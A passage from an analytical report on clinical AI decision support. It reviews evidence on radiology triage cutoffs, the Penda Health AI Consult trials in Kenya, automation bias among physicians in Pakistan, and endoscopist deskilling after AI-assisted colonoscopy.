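Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued in a journal editorial that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, one model they propose assigns some cases to AI and others to radiologists, depending on how complex and clear the cases are, and has the two handle the rest together. They present this as a way to avoid both over-trusting AI and neglecting it. Parts of the idea are already in use. The Swedish breast screening trial used AI scores to decide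 whether one or two readers examined each scan, and some eye screening systems give results without a specialist.

### When the software's confidence is wrong

Sorting cases by confidence requires one or two cutoffs. The software might report an X-ray as normal if the probability of disease is below 2%, and send everything else to a radiologist. A second, higher cutoff could let it diagnose disease when the probability is high enough. Automatic reporting of normal chest X-rays uses only the lower cutoff. The rule is safe if the probabilities are accurate, but they may not remain accurate when the software is moved to another hospital.

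Suppose 5% of patients had the disease at the hospital where developers adjusted the software, and 15% have it at a new hospital. Even if the disease looks the same on the images, the true odds at the new hospital are about 3.4 times what the software reports. Of every 1,000 patients cleared at a stated probability of 1%, about 33 would be sick instead of ten, even though the AUROC might not change.

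A hospital that knows its own disease rate can correct this with the same factor, but correcting a model that relies on a spurious correlate is harder. For example, the COVID-19 detector that relied on side markers correctly ruled out the disease in one patient, but its near-certainty came partly from the letter in the corner. A confidence cutoff would have let the software decide that case alone.

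Under ordinary decision support, a radiologist has some chance of catching such errors. When the software reports cases alone, the hospital has to look for these errors deliberately. It could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images without knowing the software's result. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain about ten sick patients instead of the expected three, which should be enough to show that something is wrong. The sample has to come from the cleared patients because the hospital can't find errors among them by checking only the cases that doctors already read.

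An AI's confidence can also be useful when a radiologist reads every case. Nina Kottler told Knowable Magazine that AI tools should give a confidence estimate with each answer instead of just a yes or no, because no radiologist can know the weaknesses of every tool. But the radiologists in the Stanford experiment had such estimates and did worse when the AI was unsure. They seem to have also needed help interpreting the estimates.

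### Changing only the order of reading

Software for suspected strokes or bleeding in the brain often changes only the order in which radiologists read the scans. A person still reads every scan, so a mistake by the software should cause a delay rather than a missed diagnosis.

The delay can matter. Suppose twelve scans are waiting, each takes ten minutes to read, and the software moves three from the back of the queue to the front. A patient in fourth place with a bleed that the software missed now waits 30 minutes longer. If one in five flagged scans shows a bleed, most of the scans moved ahead of this patient's will show no bleed. A hospital needs to measure waiting times for all patients with a bleed, because the average for flagged patients alone would almost certainly improve even if unflagged patients waited longer.

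Reordering also becomes more like full automation if radiologists start to treat unflagged scans as probably normal. The breast screening readers found fewer cancers when the software had marked nothing, and putting a scan at the back of the queue could also suggest to radiologists that it is normal.

### Objections to removing the clinician

One objection to sorting is that doctors know things the software does not. In the Stanford experiment, the clinical history made radiologists more accurate, and their own estimates helped to predict the specialists' verdict even after accounting for the AI's prediction. Developers could give the AI the history too, but privacy rules make large collections of such notes hard to obtain. Defenders of sorting can reply that the history matters most when the image is ambiguous, and those cases would go to a doctor. This reply is weaker for a patient whose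 X-ray looks clearly normal but whose symptoms suggest otherwise, because the software would clear the image without anyone comparing it with the symptoms.

Another objection, from Curtis Langlotz, is that people and software miss different patients, so removing either one loses some diagnoses. The combined AUROC of 0.88 in the Stanford experiment shows that using both could help, but radiologists did not get that benefit from looking at the AI's prediction. A hospital might get it by having radiologists record their own probability and using a formula to combine it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues point out that radiologists might then change what they report. For example, a radiologist who expected the formula to dilute their opinion could exaggerate it.

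Sorting might also lead radiologists to raise more false alarms, because those who know that the software has removed the easy cases may expect disease in every case that remains. The calculation of the best division used readings from an ordinary mixture of cases, so it does not include this effect.

Radiologists might also learn to use the AI better, which would remove much of the reason for excluding them. Those in the experiment had seen 50 examples with the AI's output beforehand, and this was not enough. Months of use with feedback might be enough, or might make them careless. Few trials can show which would happen. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose starting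 and stopping the assistance at different times for different clinicians, which would separate the effect of first seeing the advice from the effect of getting used to it.

Rajpurkar does not think AI is ready to take over a radiologist's routine work. "We're not there yet," he says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, about systems that could handle a senior trainee doctor's range of tasks. He suggests that independent bodies might certify such systems, with advice from people who have run them in hospitals.

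## Language model assistants in primary care and the trial in Kenya

The radiologists in the Stanford experiment got a probability for each finding on one image, whereas a language model can comment on a whole consultation, including the questions a clinician forgot to ask and the drugs they prescribed. Much of the evidence on such assistants comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, then work under supervision for a year, and often have no senior colleague to ask.

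### How AI Consult works

Penda's assistant, AI Consult, is part of the electronic patient record. It sends OpenAI's language model GPT-4o what the officer has typed, without the patient's name, along with a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good answers. It runs whenever the officer finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medication (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). The reply has a colour, a reason for the colour, and an action to consider.

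- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the officer has to acknowledge it before going on.

Even after a red alert, the officer can leave the diagnosis and the prescription as they were, so this is a soft stop. The officer also has to write something before the software comments on it, which mostly puts AI Consult at the first oversight point, where the clinician decides before seeing the advice. (An alert about the patient's history can still influence the diagnosis, which the officer enters later.)

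Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the software's checks right. In early tests the software checked the notes when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda also had to adjust the threshold for a red alert, because the software at first raised too many about gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but resolving them would have required far longer notes than the clinics normally keep, so Penda relaxed the rule. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

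### The earlier version and its harmful advice

The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the officer pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits in which officers had pressed the button. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the visits, but in 62% the officer changed nothing in response.

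Some of the errors occurred because the model did not account for local conditions and usage. It flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although readings are lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also misread "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In a parallel study, officers said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit their clinics.

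The panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of these (58%), some or all of it appeared in the officer's final notes, whereas officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. A general reluctance to change the notes could produce both figures, even if officers did not prefer bad advice to good. When the researchers audited the 37 most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. An officer who left the notes unchanged would count as having adopted the harmful advice in such a case, and as having ignored the advice when it was good. This may be only part of the explanation, because the audit did not cover the 78 less serious cases.

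### The quality-improvement study with OpenAI

Penda replaced the button with the automatic version in January 2025 and gave it to about half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared visits with and without it, 39,849 in all, by 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians read de-identified clinical notes from the visits and rated them for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult per error avoided |
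|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without AI Consult and a treatment error in more than half of them.

But the raters could judge only what the officer had written down. AI Consult prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, so the notes can improve even if the patient receives the same care. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where this effect seems most likely. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

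The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group during the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning. The clinicians were probably learning both some medicine and what to type to avoid a red alert.

Seven of the 18 authors, including two of the four listed for correspondence, worked for OpenAI, which makes the model. Ten others worked for Penda and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated the visits, and its ratings showed larger reductions than the physicians' did, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors. GPT-4.1 might give better ratings to notes written with help from another OpenAI model, so the physicians' lower figures are safer to rely on.

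### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that followed, which measured patient outcomes. A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and 9,691 of their patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Three of the 15 authors worked for Penda and none for OpenAI.

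The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each event independently. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

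| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of failure with AI Consult could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. The estimated absolute difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

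Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Detecting a modest difference in more serious outcomes, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

The trial may also understate what AI Consult can do. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could pass on what they had learned. Many in the control group had probably used the earlier version. Penda already audited its officers' work regularly, so clinics with weaker supervision might gain more. However, officers in those clinics might find it harder to act on the advice if tests and drugs were unavailable.

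### Why the crude rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

Before adjustment, patients in the AI group did slightly worse (2.2% compared with 2.0%, an odds ratio of 1.08), but after adjustment they appeared to do better. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. The following numbers are invented to show how.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
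| Clinic A | 20 of 400 fail (5%) | 36 of 900 fail (4%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 600 fail (2%) | 1 of 100 fails (1%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,000 fail (3.2%) | 37 of 1,000 fail (3.7%) |

In each clinic, patients do better with AI. They do worse with AI overall because most of the AI group attend clinic A, where failure is more common with or without AI. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

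The real trial had the same kind of imbalance, because the statistician randomised officers, not patients, and some officers saw far more patients than others. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance is a likely cause. The estimated effect favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, as one would expect if the imbalance caused the reversal. This support is limited, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

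Differences between officers could also contribute. If a few officers in the AI group had unusually many failures, the adjusted analysis would attribute some of these to the officers rather than the software. But there were only 196 failures among 103 officers, fewer than two each, so it is hard to separate an officer's own failure rate from the effect of AI Consult. The adjusted ratio is the better of the two estimates, and it is still compatible with no effect.

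### Better notes, and no sign of harm

The notes clearly improved. In a review of 2,000 visits, the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record each had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating with AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues call this strong evidence of better care as well as better documentation. The claim about care is doubtful, because officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, which would make their notes look well reasoned even if care had not improved.

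Measures of what officers did changed little with AI Consult. Officers made the correct decision about whether to give antibiotics for 42% of patients with a fever when they had AI Consult and 46% when they did not. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with AI Consult and 5.5% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the language model cost. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the four cents do not include installing or maintaining the software.

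The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and the reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. The paper's abstract concludes that the assistance "was safe", but its discussion cautions that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. For example, if the software seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, a group of 4,693 patients would have about a 40% chance of including no such case.

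### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified, which could mean that officers accepted bad advice or neglected good advice. A flow diagram in Agweyu and colleagues' paper gives the numbers needed to distinguish these two errors.

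| | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate advice | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral advice | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate advice | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Response judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

The panel nearly always criticised officers for neglecting advice. It considered 92% of the outright overrides unjustified, but only 8% of the full acceptances. Of the 716 unjustified responses, 487 came from officers who had followed the advice in part. Under-reliance was thus much more common than automation bias, as it was among the radiologists who gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

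Overriding was also a poor filter for bad advice. Officers rejected 206 safe recommendations and 17 unsafe ones, or about 12 safe ones for each unsafe one. They followed 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (60%) at least in part. By the formula for final error, with partial acceptance counted as acceptance, officers who rejected unsafe advice at this rate would reduce errors only if they rejected less than about 2% of the correct advice, but they rejected 22%.

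This may make the officers look worse than they were. The panel worked from the records, while the officer was with the patient and might have known that they could not pay for a test. A panel member who reads the AI's advice before judging the officer may also be anchored by it. Some partial responses must have been sensible, because the panel rated 424 of the recommendations as only "mostly" safe, which suggests that an officer could have had reason to omit something. Still, the panel approved of only 86 of the 573 partial responses.

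The review also covers only red alerts, so the 92% measures how often those alerts were sound, not how many dangerous mistakes got a green tick.

Many of the illnesses people bring to a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer does, and 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure, so the trial's result might have been inconclusive even if officers had followed more of the advice. Comparing patients whose officers followed the alerts with those whose officers did not would not show whether better uptake would have helped, because it has the same problem as the comparison of prompt and late responses to sepsis alerts. To find out, a trial would have to randomise officers to something that changes how often they follow the advice.

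### Wrong advice for physicians with AI training

Trials in Pakistan found the opposite problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

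| | Correct advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 |
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in the reasoning score was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

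KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from a Saudi university, describes the 14-point difference as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians". This is a mistake, because the comparison group had correct advice from the same model. The correct advice may account for some of the difference, so the trial does not show how the misled physicians would have done on their own.

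The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because all the participants had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. But the participants were still quite vulnerable to the model's errors after 20 hours of training that included warnings about them.

A tendency to keep the first plausible answer may explain both why the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice and why the officers in Kenya neglected good advice. The physicians could see the AI's answer before settling on their own, whereas the officers had already written a diagnosis or ordered a drug and had to change it to accept the advice. This explanation is speculative, since the studies also differed in the clinicians' training and in whether the patients were real. It fits the experiments in which clinicians decided before seeing advice, although some general practitioners in those experiments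 still gave up correct diagnoses when they saw wrong advice.

### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

When a doctor and an AI give the same wrong answer, the doctor may have copied the AI or been misled by the same features of the case. A simulation in Spain distinguished these possibilities by running the AI in every consultation but showing its suggestions to the doctor in only about half. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family physicians talk to simulated patients in 260 consultations. An assistant based on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it listened and suggested diagnoses. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of them.

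| Physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's | AI visible | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| When the AI was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Physicians who could not see the AI still made the same mistake as the AI in 40% of the cases where it was wrong. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matching errors made with the AI visible would have occurred anyway, and only about eight would be due to seeing it. Even that estimate of eight is uncertain, because the difference between 57% with the AI visible and 40% without it could be due to chance. Similarly, some of the officers in Kenya who followed the 25 unsafe recommendations may have already planned to do the same thing.

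Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and seeing the assistant raised the overall adjusted share of consultations in which one of them was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. But physicians without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up, which made the comparison easier for the AI than ordinary practice would. One of the three authors also works for the company that makes the assistant. The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to do slight harm in the easiest. But the researchers defined difficulty by how well physicians had done without the AI, so some of this pattern would appear by chance even if the assistant had the same effect on every case.

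### A warning light from other models

Physicians learn from training that the AI is sometimes wrong, but not when. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to show them when. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, and again put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also got a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. It showed them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

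Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If wrong advice did about as much damage as in the earlier trial, the nudge would have undone roughly half of it, but the true share could be much smaller. The trial tested the rating and the general figure together, so it can't separate their effects. The rating probably helped more because, like a second opinion, it identified the particular recommendations that were wrong.

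Using other models to check a language model's advice is useful in a clinic only if they can recognise errors that occur naturally. In the trial, the researchers inserted the errors, and the checking models were not especially likely to make the same ones. A language model's own mistakes may be harder for other models to catch, since companies train these models on much of the same text. For example, all of them might misjudge an oxygen reading taken at Nairobi's altitude and show a green light.

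Wrong advice was also far more common in the trial than it is likely to be in practice. Suppose the checking models flag 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of the warnings are justified. Among the red alerts in Kenya, the panel rated 42 recommendations as unsafe and 918 as safe. The same check would flag about 34 of the unsafe recommendations and 92 of the safe ones, so only 27% of the warnings would be justified. The unjustified warnings would give officers who already neglected much of the good advice a new reason to neglect it.

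## Colonoscopy and the loss of skill when the AI is switched off

The trials in Kenya and Pakistan measured how advice affected the case in front of the doctor. Regular use of software may also weaken doctors' ability to work without it, an effect called deskilling. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects its lining, mostly while drawing the camera back out. The main aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them during the procedure.

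### Boxes on a live video

Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. Some systems also play a sound. The endoscopist takes a closer look and either removes the polyp or decides the box is a false alarm and moves on. This is the second oversight point, where the clinician sees the case and the software's answer together. The endoscopist can easily ignore a box, but may have no time to form a judgement before it appears.

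The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system. Nearly 78% liked the AI software, but half thought it gave too many false alerts and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it helps with polyps that the endoscopist overlooks on the screen but not with those hidden behind a fold.

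### What the randomised trials found

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. It differs from sensitivity because nobody knows how many of the other patients also had one. Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, cite studies of patients who had two colonoscopies in a row, in which the first missed about 26% of adenomas. They also cite evidence that each additional percentage point in the detection rate is associated with about 3% fewer cancers between examinations. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* reports Dutch screening data suggesting that missed polyps can still matter more than four years later.

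Shinozaki and colleagues pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The adenoma detection rate was higher with the software in 42 of them. For the three systems with the firmest evidence, the relative increase ranged from 15% to 26%. If endoscopists normally find adenomas in 25% of patients, they would find them in one more patient for every 15 to 27 colonoscopies with the software.

Most of the additional polyps found with AI are small. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, but the detection rate for advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) found a gain for polyps of up to 5 millimetres and almost none for larger ones, though its evidence was weak. Endoscopists also remove 39% more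 hyperplastic polyps with AI, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, which describes many of these removals as unnecessary.

It is therefore uncertain whether the software prevents cancer, and current guidance recommends neither for nor against its routine use. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found cancer within 6 to 36 months in 0.11% of patients after AI was introduced, compared with 0.21% before. But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them.

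### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The centres installed detection software in November and December 2021 for a randomised trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

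The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation to allow endoscopists time to get used to the software.

| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

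The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the reason for the examination and differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that he suspected over-reliance.

The adenomas that endoscopists missed were probably mostly small. Endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too low to rule out a drop in more serious findings.

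Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may also have inflated the apparent benefit of AI in earlier trials. Their endoscopists did worse on AI-off days than on AI-on days, so the software seemed to help, but detection had been higher still before it was introduced. If control groups in other trials included endoscopists who had come to depend on the software, those trials would have overstated its benefit in the same way.

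### Whether the software caused it

The trial randomised days after installation, but the comparison between before and after installation was not randomised. The trial also had no group of endoscopists who worked without the software throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate.

Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been able to wait may have had fewer adenomas. The statistical adjustment cannot rule this out, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after. Endoscopists may also have hurried, but it is unclear whether they were busier overall, because they no longer did screening examinations. The study has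 no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues say that the second group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised detection. They are right about men, but sedation had no clear link with detection in their data. The second group was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. Adenomas are less common in younger people, but such a small age difference probably explains little of the drop.

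The results from days when the AI was on do not show whether clinicians lost skill or patients in the second period had about a fifth fewer adenomas. Either would lower detection on all days, and the software would recover part of the loss when it was on.

The size of the fall also varied between centres.

| | Before AI | After, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
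| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That may explain why those centres fell more than the others, but not readily why the average of all four fell. The drop was also concentrated among the five female endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The researchers had no explanation for this difference, and five endoscopists are too few to support one.

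If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive, as Budzyń and colleagues also suggest, rather than less skilled. They had decades of practice and still did nearly half of their examinations unaided, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Attention might return quickly once the software is gone, whereas a lost skill would take practice to regain.

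### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI detection software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 done without it in similar patients. Unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25%.

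The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but points out that the team included developers of the software. It also says that the fall in the Polish study occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 were experienced. Three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss of skill due to AI.

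A different worry about the Japanese data is that AI may distract endoscopists from serious growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without AI and 0.7% with it, and that adenomas with severely abnormal cells were also more common without it. The counts in the Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* show a smaller difference. In groups with equal numbers of patients, endoscopists found 79 severely abnormal adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The percentages differ more because they appear to be shares of all the adenomas found, and AI adds many tiny ones to that total.

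Endoscopists found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, a difference that is harder to dismiss. But these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the AI's on-screen boxes are unlikely to have caused endoscopists to overlook 15 of them. The Japanese team thinks the groups probably differed in ways the matching did not capture.

The most direct test of lasting deskilling is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

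| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group did better with AI than in a period before they had used it, so deskilling in the control group can't explain that gain. Neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval overlaps with the Polish one, so the trial does not rule out a moderate decline.

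The two studies also differed in what they measured and when. The Norwegian trial excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where a loss of attention might show most. It also tested endoscopists after they had stopped using AI, while those in Poland were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once endoscopists stop using the software. Even if so, the problem would remain at hospitals that keep using it.

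### Why unaided skill matters for an override

When the software misses an adenoma, the endoscopist has to find it without a box marking it. Suppose an endoscopist finds 74 of every 100 adenomas unaided, and later only 58, a decline of about a fifth, as in Poland. Suppose also that they accept every correct box and that their misses are independent of the software's. The next table shows how many of the 100 adenomas they would miss.

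| | Finds 74 unaided | Finds 58 unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks 90 | 3 | 4 |
| Software marks 50 | 13 | 21 |
| Software off | 26 | 42 |

With good software switched on, the decline in skill makes endoscopists miss one or two more adenomas in every 100, and a hospital that measured only assisted colonoscopies might never notice. They miss 16 more when the software is off and eight more when it works badly, for example on a kind of growth that was rare in its training data. Real losses with the software on would probably be larger, because endoscopists may assume that nothing is there when the software draws no box, as readers did in the breast screening experiments.

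Poor technique would make this worse. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues and their critics both cite, endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI. If they also inspect less of the bowel wall, the software cannot compensate, because it has no images of the parts they skip.

### Keeping the skill

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should schedule regular practice without AI and measure assisted and unaided detection separately. They suggest that endoscopists may be shifting attention from spotting polyps to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let unaided skill lapse. The Polish study did not measure those other tasks. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and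 Uri Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees.

No study described here has tested these unaided sessions as a remedy, and the evidence is mixed. After the Polish centres installed the software, they did 47% of examinations without it. If AI caused the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. Sessions with feedback on what the endoscopist missed might work better than just turning the software off, but this also needs testing.

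In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues say their study generates hypotheses and call for trials. A trial could randomly assign endoscopists to start using AI now or a year later, then compare their unaided detection in the same months, so that any change in patients or workload would affect both groups. A third group with scheduled practice would show whether that practice works as a remedy.

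Instead of marking polyps, software can give feedback on how thoroughly the endoscopist inspects the bowel. *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* (Cold, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews randomised trials of such systems. The feedback addresses technique, which marking polyps does not, but comparing colonoscopy with and without feedback cannot show whether endoscopists keep any improvement after the feedback stops.

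Opinions differ on whether trainees should have detection software. Pedersen and colleagues would give them priority because less experienced endoscopists gained most. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that the software could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until it is removed. The Norwegian trial cannot settle this, because all its participants had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies. A trainee who uses the software from the first day may never develop the skill to work without it, and researchers could not compare their work before and after AI.

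## United States law on which software escapes device review, and who is liable

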